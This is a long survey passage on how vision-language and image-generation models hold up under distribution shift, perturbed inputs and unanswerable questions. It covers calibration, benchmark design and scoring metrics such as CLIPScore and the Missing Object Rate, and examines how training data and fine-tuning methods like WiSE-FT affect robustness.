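Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports that its method cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen3-VL models from 42.1% to 9.8%. However, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the model's written reasoning and measured how much its stated confidence changed. The model's confidence in what it saw changed little in 64–73% of cases before this training and in 70–79% after it. Its stated confidence became more accurate on average without depending more on its reasoning.

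### Questions with no right answer

When the dog, wolf and cat classifier received a teapot, the image was unfamiliar because its class wasn't on the list. A generative model has no such list, but a question can still lack a valid answer. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, define three cases, illustrated here with a photo of a dog:

- **Absent answer:** the question is "What animal is this?" and the options are wolf, cat and horse.
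- **Incompatible answers:** the question is the same, but the options are red, blue and green.
- **Incompatible question:** the question is "What color is the boat?"

MM-UPD modifies MMBench questions to make them unsolvable and pairs each one with its original. According to *Dr. No* (2026), the main score is dual accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model answers the original correctly and declines the unsolvable version. A model that always declines gets every unsolvable question right but has a dual accuracy of zero. If a model answers 80 of 100 originals correctly and declines 50 of the 100 unsolvable versions, its dual accuracy may be anywhere from 30% to 50%, depending on how often it does both in the same pair.

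Miyai and colleagues found that most models, including GPT-4V and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, struggled to varying degrees to detect unanswerable questions, even when they did well on the original questions. The models tested date from early 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Contrastive models may help. *CLIP-UP* (2025) uses CLIP to help a generative model detect such questions without retraining the whole model.

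### OODBench: common objects that are hard to see

*OODBench* uses "OOD" for something else. Its categories are ordinary ones, such as cars and cups, so in the terms used here it measures accuracy under distribution shift. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) look for objects that are not the main subject of the image or that have an unusual form:

1. Take everyday and street photos in which people have already labelled the objects.
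2. For each labelled object, use CLIP and BLIP-2 to score how well the image matches the category name.
3. Flag the object if its score is below 0.05 or if another category scores higher.
4. Call it "hard" if both models flag it and "simple" if only one does, then have people inspect a sample.

The final set has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. Each object appears in two of them, "Does this image contain a cup?" and "Does this image not contain a cup?" Accuracy is in percent, and guessing gives 50%:

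| Model | Not flagged | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |

All ten models lost between 22 and 33 points on the hard set. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on hard objects to 73.5% but cut GPT-4o's accuracy on unflagged pairs to 78.1%.

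Part of the loss comes from the paired questions. On the hard set, LLaVA-NeXT answered one version of the question correctly for 41% of objects and the other version for 85%. It must therefore have given the same reply to both versions for at least 43% of objects, which is contradictory whatever the image shows. On unflagged pairs, the two figures were almost equal. The model apparently defaults to one reply when it can't find the object.

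### Does selection by contrastive models bias the test?

LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, which Lin and colleagues list as having a CLIP encoder, lost 22 and 24 points, while the two InternVL models, with a different encoder, lost 32 and 33. These results show no sign that choosing examples CLIP gets wrong disadvantaged models built on CLIP, although it did disadvantage CLIP itself on ImageNet-D.

Lin and colleagues also replaced the models used for selection with GroupViT and LiT, and rebuilt the part of the test based on MSCOCO. The accuracy of four generative models changed by at most 2.2 points. But all these selectors match images to text in a similar way, so they may have the same weaknesses. Having people choose difficult objects, or using an object detector trained without captions, would test the selection more independently.

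The rule in step 3 is a bigger concern, because only one category can score highest for an image. In a kitchen photo with a stove, a cup and an apple, the rule as printed flags at least two of the three, however clearly they are visible. *OODBench* therefore probably measures how well models notice secondary objects more than how they handle unfamiliar ones. The comparison set pairs images and categories at random. If many of those categories are absent from their images, the models' high accuracy on this set mostly shows that they can tell when an object is missing.

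The number of selecting models also affects the difficulty. Accuracy was highest with one selector, lowest with two, and mostly rose again with three. Lin and colleagues chose two because they consider the resulting set closest to what is unfamiliar to generative models. But their evidence is that the models did worst on it, so the size of the reported drop partly reflects that choice.

### Refusing and answering

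A model that declines difficult questions makes fewer mistakes but helps less often. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions about blurry photos right, and a user sets a minimum confidence for accepting an answer (invented figures):

| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Right answers | Accuracy on answered questions | Cost if a refusal is ¼ as bad as an error | Cost if it is ½ as bad |
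|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 70 | 70% | 30 | 30 |
| 60% | 80% | 64 | 80% | 21 | 26 |
| 90% | 50% | 47 | 94% | 15.5 | 28 |

The strictest setting has the highest accuracy, but it also discards 23 answers that would have been right. It is the best choice if refusals do little harm, while the middle setting is better if a refusal is half as bad as an error. Confidence thresholds only work if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for nearly every answer, most thresholds will accept almost everything or almost nothing.

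Reports of accuracy should include coverage, the share of questions a model answered. Borszukovszki and colleagues left refusals out of both accuracy and ECE. GPT-4V had the lowest ECE on the hard questions, but it refused more often than the other two models, so the three were scored on different sets of questions.

Models can also decline to answer at the wrong times. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) gave ten models a video, a sound and a text about the same thing, then replaced one, two or all three with material about something else. Each question had an option to decline. According to human annotators, declining was almost never right when two inputs had been replaced, and right about 98% of the time when all three had. The models declined too often when two inputs had been replaced and far too rarely when all three had, and in the latter case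 their confidence still ranged from about 60% to 100%.

The first of these errors is debatable, since declining seems reasonable if the video shows a dog, the sound is a bell and the text describes a guitar. The annotators probably accepted the original answer because the options usually didn't include one that fit the replacements. The second error is clearer, and step-by-step prompting didn't reliably fix it. This prompting raised Gemini 2.0's accuracy on matching inputs from 90% to 96%, but lowered its rate of correct refusals from 81% to 51% when everything had been replaced.

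### A theoretical limit on the loss

*Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, examines the most damage a distribution shift can do. It starts from mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If a model writes "a photo" for every image, its responses reveal nothing about the images, so the mutual information is zero. The paper uses this to define effective mutual information, which measures how relevant a model's responses are to its queries.

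It then proves an upper bound on how much this measure can differ between shifted data and data like those used for instruction tuning (training on example requests and responses). The bound depends on how far the images and the texts have each moved from the tuning data. If neither has moved much, the difference must be small, but a large shift doesn't necessarily produce a large difference. Severely darkening images, for example, barely lowered scores in Saxena and colleagues' tests.

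Experiments on real benchmark data covered 61 shift scenarios and agreed with the theory. They support using the distance from the tuning data as a warning that performance may drop, but not as a way to identify which answers will be wrong. Mutual information alone doesn't measure correctness, since a model that called every dog a wolf and every wolf a dog would score as high on it as one that was always right. Measuring the distance also requires a sample of the tuning data, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

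## Captioning and image generation under perturbed inputs

Many different captions can describe one photo correctly, and many different images can fit one prompt, so a perturbed input may change a model's output without making it wrong. Robustness here means that the output keeps its meaning. Checking this requires a word-matching formula, another model or a person, and any error in that check affects the measured robustness.

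### Scoring captions

Older scores compare a caption with reference captions that people wrote for the same photo. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest series of words that the caption and a reference share in the same order. Suppose the reference is "a tabby kitten sleeping on a bed". The wrong caption "a woman sleeping on a bed" shares five words with it, while the correct caption "a striped cat naps on the mattress" shares only two. CIDEr compares short word sequences and gives more weight to those that are rare across the dataset, so "kitten" counts for more than "on a". A CIDEr score isn't a percentage and can exceed 100.

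CLIPScore, which Hessel and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no references:

CLIPScore = 2.5 · max( cosine of image and caption, 0 )

A cosine of 0.30 gives a CLIPScore of 0.75. *VCRScore* (2025) reports that CLIPScore had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.51 on one set of captions and 0.65 on a larger one, while scores based on word overlap had low correlations. In a robustness test, the evaluator should score the caption of a blurred photo against the clean photo, because blur would also disturb the scorer.

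CHAIR is a narrower measure, which *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) defines as the share of objects named in a caption that aren't in the image. If a caption names a dog, a frisbee and a bench, and only the bench is missing from the image, CHAIR is one third. It doesn't count omissions, so the caption "a dog" would get a perfect score of zero for the same image.

Another option is to compare a model's caption for a clean photo with its caption for the corrupted version, though the two can be consistent and still be wrong. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (2024) did this with CLIP's text encoder and found that captioners built on large language models were more consistent than others.

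### Captions of corrupted photos

Qiu and colleagues applied the 17 image perturbations from their retrieval tests to MSCOCO photos and scored the captions. Zoom blur did the most harm, cutting BLIP's CIDEr score from 133.3 to 45.9 and that of GRIT, another captioning model, from 144.0 to 56.1. Frosted-glass blur lowered each model's score by only four or five points.

They also compared BLIP and GRIT with three models built on large language models, using ROUGE-L. Their printed averages for BLIP and GRIT are too low, apparently because they divided the sum of 17 scores by 18. These are the corrected figures:

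| Model | Clean photos | Average over 17 perturbations | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 60.0 | 52.8 | 11.9% |
| GRIT | 60.7 | 55.2 | 9.1% |
| LLaVA | 68.6 | 60.9 | 11.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 71.1 | 65.1 | 8.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 64.2 | 58.0 | 9.6% |

The printed losses of 16.8% for BLIP and 14.2% for GRIT made the other three models look clearly more robust, but most of that advantage disappears after the correction. The choice of score matters more than the choice of model. BLIP's captions lost 26% by CIDEr, more than twice their loss by ROUGE-L. When "kitten" becomes "woman" in a caption, most of the common words stay the same, so ROUGE-L understates the damage.

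### Eleven ways to adapt a captioner

*Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) examines whether robustness depends on how developers adapt a model to a task. Its main model joins a CLIP ResNet-101 to BART, a small language model. The paper compares full fine-tuning, which updates all the language model's weights, with ten methods that train only small added modules, low-rank changes to the weights or a learned prompt.

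The tests used 96 image corruptions and 87 text corruptions, counting each severity separately. The table gives the share of clean performance that the adapted models kept at the highest severity. It leaves out methods that did poorly on clean data.

| Task | Images corrupted | Text corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, questions about photos | 84.8–85.8% | 73.7–77.6% |
| GQA, questions about everyday scenes | 82.5–91.2% | 63.9–70.3% |
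| NLVR2, statements about pairs of photos | 90.0–92.0% | 87.1–90.1% |
| MSCOCO captions (CIDEr) | 67.7–69.9% | not tested |

In captioning, all 11 adaptation methods kept a similar share of their clean performance on perturbed inputs, within about two points of each other. Full fine-tuning kept 68.4%, and a method that trained only 2.7% as many parameters kept 69.9%. Training on more examples raised clean performance but didn't reliably raise the share kept.

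A direct comparison misleadingly makes captioning look much more fragile than question answering, because models can answer many questions without seeing the image. When Chen and colleagues replaced every photo with a blank white one, the models kept more than half of their accuracy on the three question sets. Less than half of the accuracy on VQAv2 therefore depends on the photo, and a 15% loss of accuracy is at least 30% of that part. Captioners, which depend entirely on the image, lost about the same share.

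The results with blank photos also help explain why these models were more sensitive to corrupted text than to corrupted images, the reverse of what Qiu and colleagues concluded. When a model can guess many answers from the question alone, damaging the question does more harm. Some of the text edits also delete nouns or verbs, which may make the question impossible to answer.

### Newer captioners

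*Robust-U1*, which restores a damaged photo before describing it, includes a comparison on R-Bench, a benchmark of realistic image damage. A language model scores each caption against a reference. Here are the scores out of 100 at three levels of damage:

| Model | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 37.8 | 37.0 | 33.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.5 | 37.5 | 34.8 |
| InternVL-4B | 36.7 | 30.4 | 28.5 |
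| BAGEL | 46.9 | 46.3 | 42.9 |
| Robust-U1 | 82.7 | 80.6 | 76.4 |

The four ordinary models, all released in 2025 or earlier, had scores that fell by 8% to 22% between low and high damage. The comparison has no scores for clean photos, so the total drop is unknown.

Robust-U1 is a further-trained version of BAGEL, and its 36-point lead over BAGEL at low damage is too large to come mainly from robustness. It lost 6.3 points from low to high damage, more than BAGEL's 4.0. A version that answered without using its restored image still scored 61.0 at low damage, well above BAGEL. Part of the gain probably comes from learning to write captions more like the references.

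Training an encoder to withstand worst-case attacks doesn't seem to help with ordinary image corruption. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) compared such encoders with plain CLIP on corrupted MSCOCO photos, and plain CLIP gave the best captions under every type of corruption tested.

### The Missing Object Rate

In text-to-image generation, the prompt may be perturbed by a typing error or a rewording. A common score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of image features in two collections. FID doesn't use the prompt, so it can't show whether a requested object is missing. It also depends on sample size. For Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator from 2022, keyboard errors raised FID by 44% when Qiu and colleagues generated four images per caption and by 83% when they generated 16.

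They therefore introduced the Missing Object Rate (MOR), which counts objects:

1. Take an MSCOCO caption and the list of objects that annotators labelled in its photo, such as cat, pillow and desk.
2. Generate images from the original caption and from a perturbed version.
3. Give both sets of images to GLIP, a detector that searches for objects by name, with the same list of names.
4. Count the objects that it finds with a confidence above a threshold, and compute

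MOR = (N_perturbed − N_original) / N_original

Suppose the detector finds 200 objects in the images from the original captions and 176 in those from the misspelled captions. Then MOR is −24/200, or −12%. Despite its name, MOR measures the change in the number of objects found, so a more negative value means more are missing. If the generator leaves out a desk with both the original and the misspelled caption, MOR is zero. The labels may also include objects that the caption never mentions.

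These are averages for Stable Diffusion with 16 images per caption, calculated from the results for each kind of edit:

| Edits to the prompt | MOR, threshold 0.7 | MOR, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | −9.5% | −2.9% |
| Words | −4.5% | −0.7% |
| Sentences | +0.1% | +1.1% |

Character errors do the most harm, as in retrieval, but about two thirds of their effect disappears with the lower threshold. Many of the "missing" objects must therefore be present in a form that the detector recognises with less confidence. MOR counts both objects that the generator left out and objects that it drew badly as missing.

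A weak detector can also count well-drawn objects as missing. *EPIC* (2026), which introduces a method for controlling image generators, reports such a case with GenEval, an older detector-based benchmark. GenEval's evaluator failed 227 of the method's images, but GPT-5.5 judged 190 of those correct. The audit covered only failed images, so it doesn't show how many incorrect images the evaluator passed.

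Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder, which handles misspelled words poorly. Several newer generators, such as Qwen-Image, encode the prompt with a language model instead and may be less sensitive to typing errors.

### Rewording and negation in newer generators

*MetaLogic* (2025) gave FLUX.1-dev and DALL-E 3 pairs of logically equivalent prompts with different wording and checked whether the two images matched. The images did not match in 54% of cases when only the order of the parts changed, as in "a cat and a dog" and "a dog and a cat", and in 86% when the rewording applied the distributive law. Common faults included missing, duplicated and moved objects.

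These rates need a baseline because generators start from random noise, so two images from the same prompt also differ. A prompt with "or", such as "a cat or a dog", allows two correct images that don't match, which may be why such prompts had a higher mismatch rate (62%) than prompts with "and" (45%).

A robust generator should also change the image when the prompt's meaning changes. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,800 prompts and 11 open generator setups, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. Some prompts require a property ("a red cup") and others forbid it ("a non-red cup"). The named object has to appear in both cases, so leaving out the cup doesn't count as success.

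Nine of the 11 generators did worse when a single statement in the prompt was negated. FLUX.2-klein-9B's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 29.0%, while Janus-Pro-7B's barely changed (55.2% to 54.8%). Average accuracy fell most for color, from 85.0% to 31.3%. Missing or extra objects can explain little of this drop, since they caused at most 15 points of failure with the positive prompts. If the generators had ignored "non-red" in a prompt for a non-red cup, many cups would have come out in other colors and passed. Naming a color therefore seems to make it more likely to appear, even when the prompt forbids it. Elfatairy and colleagues leave a direct test of this, using a prompt that mentions no color, for future work.

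Prompts with several requirements were hard for the image generators, however they were worded. When a prompt contained two positive and two negated statements, the best generator satisfied all four in 8.4% of its images.

### Judging images with a contrastive model

Evaluators often apply CLIPScore to generated images, with the prompt in place of the caption. The scorer may then share the generator's weaknesses. For example, when the prompt is Winoground's "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", CLIP may score a picture of plants around a lightbulb as high as a correct one. If the generator also uses a CLIP text encoder, the same confusion can cause the error and prevent CLIPScore from detecting it. *When Cultures Meet* (2025) lists negation, spatial relations and misattributed attributes among CLIPScore's other weaknesses.

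The circularity does less harm when the likely error is a missing or wrong object, which contrastive models usually detect. *Robustness in Both Domains* attacked the CLIP text encoders of SDXL, an image generator, by changing characters in its prompts. Images made with the hardened LEAF encoders had clearly higher CLIPScores than those made with the original encoders. The scorer was another CLIP model, but it compared each image with the unaltered caption, so the changed characters couldn't directly distort the score. The result is good evidence that LEAF preserves the main content, but weak evidence about details such as the number or arrangement of objects.

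CLIPScore matches human ratings less closely for generated images than for captions. Its correlation with human ratings of how well an image fits its prompt was about 0.4 in *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) and 0.13 to 0.17 in *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025), where experts rated illustrations of simplified sentences. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), human ratings of quality fell by 44% over repeated edits while CLIPScore rose slightly. That comparison is too harsh, because CLIPScore measures how well an image matches a text and was not designed to measure quality.

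*Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024) found that CLIPScore tracked human ratings poorly among images that already fit their prompts well. Most images from recent generators do fit their prompts well, so CLIPScore is becoming less useful as generators improve.

### Questions and detectors as judges

An alternative is to break the prompt into parts and ask a generative vision-language model about each one. For "a non-wooden bench", the questions would be "Is there a bench?" and "Is the bench wooden?", and the model should answer "yes" and "no" if the image is correct.

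Elfatairy and colleagues compared such judges with similarity scores and with their own pipeline, which uses detectors, depth estimates and geometric rules. Three people labelled each of 600 generated images. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 100 if a scorer ranks every pair of images as people do and about 0 if it ranks them at random.

| Scorer | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 13.1 |
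| PickScore, trained on human preferences | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, one question about the whole prompt | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, a question about each part | 63.3 |
| Detector pipeline | 65.1 |
| One annotator against the other two | 71.1 |

CLIPScore's τ fell from 38.5 on prompts with a single positive statement to −1.3 on prompts with a single negated one. Each group has at most 90 images, so the exact values are uncertain, but the other five similarity and preference scores also fell. NegationCLIP, a CLIP model trained on negated captions, reached only 16.6 overall.

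The detector pipeline's small lead over Qwen isn't convincing. Elfatairy and colleagues tuned its thresholds on 140 of the same 600 images, and Qwen was ahead on two other ranking measures. The pipeline also uses a contrastive model, SigLIP 2, to identify colors and materials. This is less circular than CLIPScore because SigLIP 2 receives one cropped object and a short list of options, so it doesn't have to match colors to objects.

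Question-answering judges also handle negation poorly. When the question became "Is the bench non-wooden?", all eight judges agreed less with people about which images were correct. A judge should reverse its answer when the question is negated, but Qwen3-VL-32B did so for only 77.5% of statements and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 40.7%. Evaluators can avoid much of this by asking every question in positive form and expecting "no" where the prompt forbids something.

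## How training data, objectives, fine-tuning and prompts move each measure

Anyone building on a contrastive model can choose its training data, training objective, fine-tuning method and prompts. Each choice changes several measures, and one that raises accuracy can worsen calibration.

### Does CLIP's robustness come from its data?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so its high effective robustness could have had several causes. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, the kind of data in it, the captions, the prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss.

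"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested whether learning from captions makes a model more robust. The study recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photos. It then trained CLIP models on the photos with this text and ordinary classifiers on the same photos with class labels. When accuracy under distribution shift was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, so learning from captions added no effective robustness. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised CLIP's accuracy but didn't move it off the line.

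They also ran the reverse test, keeping the web photos and removing nearly all the language. They trained an encoder on 15 million YFCC photos with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses only images, then fine-tuned it on labels found by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two models had similar effective robustness.

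The other candidates did no better. Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet photos alone gave little or no effective robustness. Over a hundred combinations of prompts and class names changed effective robustness no more than mixing in random guesses would. (Guessing is equally bad on both test sets, so mixing it in narrows the gap between them while lowering accuracy.)

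Fang and colleagues' result is strong evidence that the training data are the main cause of robustness. Language helps indirectly, because captions let developers train on varied photos that nobody has labelled. But the study measured only accuracy, with ImageNet as the sole reference, so it doesn't show what determines calibration or shape bias.

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared six sources of captioned images and found that none was best on every shift. Training on photos from Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while training on photos from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles. On ImageNetV2, all six sources produced the same line.

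Models trained on equal parts of YFCC and LAION had effective robustness between that of models trained on each source alone, even when the total doubled from 15 to 30 million pairs. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gave the same result, so a developer can estimate how adding a source will affect effective robustness without training on the mixture. A larger mixture may still be more accurate on both test sets.

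### Overlap between training and test images

Web data might also help by containing copies of the test images. Wang and colleagues checked CLIP against YFCC100M, a public collection that supplied part of its training data, and removed test images that closely resembled any in the collection. Accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet, which they took as a sign that overlap helps with natural shifts. But removing images also changes how hard the test is. Photos with close matches on the web may show common objects in ordinary views, which would be easier for any classifier to recognize.

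It is better to keep the test and retrain the model, as Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, did. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that. They measured similarity by the cosine between CLIP image vectors. The remaining data were therefore no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. They trained a ViT-B/32 on each version, with these accuracies in percent:

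| Training data | Pairs removed | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION plus ImageNet | – | 68.7 | 59.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Without close matches to ImageNetV2 | 0.3 million | 68.8 | 59.8 | 50.5 | 72.6 |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 59.5 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Without close matches to six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 58.6 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

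An ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP would be expected to label about 14% of the sketches correctly. CLIP beat that by about 36 points before the deletion and 31 after it, so close matches explain only about five points of its lead. The deletion made no difference on ImageNetV2, which is evidence against Wang and colleagues' explanation.

However, this method removes only sketches that resemble a test image, and many others stay in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions such as drawings and paintings (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). At least 6.4% of the data left after the full deletion were renditions.

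They then built a LAION subset of 57 million photographs and trained a ViT-B/32 on it. The table compares this model with two others trained on the same number of pairs. It shows percent accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million swapped for renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
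| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP loses more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contains none. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million and 57 million image-text pairs, so adding more photographs probably wouldn't remove it.

The two experiments are compatible. CLIP needs sketches in its training data, but they don't have to be near-copies of the test sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that web-scale training gives only the "illusion" of generalization. In their own experiments, models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what they learned from photographs carried over. On shifted sets made of photographs, such as ObjectNet, models trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION.

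### What robust encoders represent

In *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues looked for internal differences between 16 robust CLIP image encoders and less robust ones of the same architectures. The less robust encoders had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, trained on its labels, or trained on Fang and colleagues' set of captioned ImageNet photos.

In most of the robust encoders, a few entries of the image vector were far larger than the rest. Crabbé and colleagues measured this with kurtosis. For a vector h with d entries, mean μ and standard deviation σ,

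kurtosis = (1/d) Σᵢ ((hᵢ − μ) / σ)⁴

and they averaged the result over ImageNet's test images. Entries that follow a bell curve give about 3. A vector of 512 entries in which only one differs from zero gives about 510.

Kurtosis was well above 3 in most of the robust encoders and about 3 in the models trained only on ImageNet images. Fine-tuning lowered both kurtosis and robustness. When Crabbé and colleagues gradually moved a model's weights from their original to their fine-tuned values, kurtosis closely followed effective robustness.

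High kurtosis could therefore serve as a sign of robustness when a company hasn't disclosed a model's training data. Low kurtosis is less informative, since some robust encoders lack these large entries. The result also doesn't show that large entries cause robustness, since both could come from training on large and varied data.

Crabbé and colleagues also counted how many distinct human concepts, such as textures and objects, each encoder represents. Robust CLIP encoders represented many concepts, but so did the non-robust CLIP models trained on captioned ImageNet photos. Training on captions probably leads an encoder to represent more concepts without making it robust, which is consistent with Fang and colleagues' findings.

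### Filtering the training data

If data matter this much, choosing them carefully should help. Tu and colleagues compared CLIP models of the same architecture trained on different collections. DFN-2B was selected by a network trained on high-quality data. CommonPool contains image-text pairs from the web, and is used here with and without a filter that keeps pairs a CLIP model scores highly. All figures are percentages. Accuracy covers ImageNet and six shifted sets, and the last column covers the fog, blur and flash corruptions at severity 5.

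| Encoder and training data | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Retrieval, Recall@5 | Accuracy under 3D corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 64 | 85 | 13 | 5 | 84 | 34 |
| ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 70 | 88 | 12 | 7 | 85 | 40 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 72 | 88 | 11 | 4 | 87 | 42 |
| ViT-L/14, DFN-2B | 78 | 91 | 7 | 4 | 88 | 50 |
| ViT-B/16, CommonPool | 43 | 73 | 6 | 7 | 64 | 19 |
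| ViT-B/16, CommonPool filtered | 53 | 77 | 11 | 7 | 72 | 26 |

DFN-2B doesn't consistently improve calibration, but it improves every other measure. ECE after temperature scaling rises from 5% to 7% with the smaller encoder and stays at 4% with the larger one.

LAION's makers used CLIP to discard badly matched pairs, although Tu and colleagues label the dataset unfiltered, so the first four rows compare two ways of filtering. The CommonPool rows are a cleaner test of filtering because both training sets come from one pool. Filtering raised accuracy by ten points even though it left fewer pairs to train on. It also raised ECE from 6% to 11% before temperature scaling, and accuracy on ImageNet-X images with unusual color fell from 58% to 56%.

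A filter can improve one measure and worsen others. For a ConvNeXt encoder, keeping only LAION images with high aesthetic scores raised accuracy by one point but lowered retrieval from 72% to 68% and accuracy under 3D corruption from 35% to 33%. A filter can also raise scores by favoring images that resemble the test sets, and the table's results don't distinguish this from a general improvement.

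### Training objectives side by side

Tu and colleagues also compared CLIP with models that they describe as other training paradigms. SigLIP uses the sigmoid loss, and BLIP-2 connects an image encoder to a language model. ViTamin is mainly a new encoder design, which its developers trained with CLIP's kind of contrastive loss. These are the larger versions, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR@95 | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Accuracy under 3D corruption |
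|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72 | 88 | 47 | 6 | 5 | 46 |
| BLIP-2 | 53 | 66 | 89 | 14 | 8 | 37 |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 75 | 91 | 40 | 7 | 4 | 46 |
| ViTamin-L | 79 | 89 | 49 | 21 | 17 | 53 |

BLIP-2 does worst on most measures, and the smaller BLIP is also weak (51% accuracy and an AUROC of 76%). ViTamin-L is the most accurate and the most robust to 3D corruption, but has by far the highest calibration error.

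The paper describes SigLIP as weak on calibration in its summary of findings but as having low calibration error in its detailed discussion. The table supports the second description. SigLIP's ECE is one point higher than CLIP's before temperature scaling and one point lower after it.

ViTamin's ECE looks suspicious because it is almost the same as 100% minus its accuracy, which is the ECE of a model that gives every image 100% confidence. ViTamin-L's reported ECE of 21% matches that value, and the smaller ViTamin, with an accuracy of 62% and an ECE of 37%, is one point below it. Real overconfidence could produce this, but so could a mistake in the multiplier applied to the cosine similarities. Temperature scaling should correct such a mistake, unless the program that fits the temperature stopped too early. Until someone checks the scores, these figures are weak evidence that ViTamin's design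 harms calibration.

The differences in the table may also have little to do with objectives, because the models were trained on different data. The plain CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on DFN-2B reaches 78% accuracy, close to ViTamin-L, and an AUROC of 91%, the same as SigLIP. Changing the data can produce gains as large as those that seem to come from new paradigms in the table. A fair test of an objective would require training the same encoder on the same data with each loss.

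### How WiSE-FT and LP-FT work

Fine-tuning on ImageNet raises accuracy on ImageNet and often lowers it on other test sets. For CLIP ViT-B/32, *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that ordinary fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 75.9%, while average accuracy on five test sets with distribution shifts fell from 48.7% to 44.2%. Accuracy rose by 8.8 points on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet, but fell by 12.3 points on ImageNet-R.

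Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found that small changes in the fine-tuning settings can greatly affect robustness, and that accuracy on the target data doesn't reveal which settings are best. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes the model as usual and then averages its weights with the original ones:

θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

Here θ₀ denotes the original weights, θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, and α is between 0 and 1. If a weight was 0.30 before fine-tuning and 0.50 after it, α = 0.5 gives 0.40. The result is a single model, so running it takes no extra compute.

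Averaging is simplest when fine-tuning has changed only the final linear classifier, because the combined model's class scores are then the average of the two models' scores. Suppose that, for a sketch of a dog, the original model scores "dog" 27 and "wolf" 22, while the fine-tuned model scores them 21 and 23. The averages are 24 and 22.5, so the combined model answers "dog". Suppose also that, for an unusual photo of a dog, the original model gives 23 and 24 and the fine-tuned model gives 28 and 22. The averages are 25.5 and 23, so the combined model again answers "dog". Averaging helps when the model that is right about an image is more confident than the model that is wrong.

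When fine-tuning has changed the whole network, averaging weights is no longer the same as averaging scores. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually gives a model no better than one with random weights. But Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high all along the path from the original CLIP weights to the fine-tuned ones. This is probably because fine-tuning started from the original weights, though the explanation is still an open problem.

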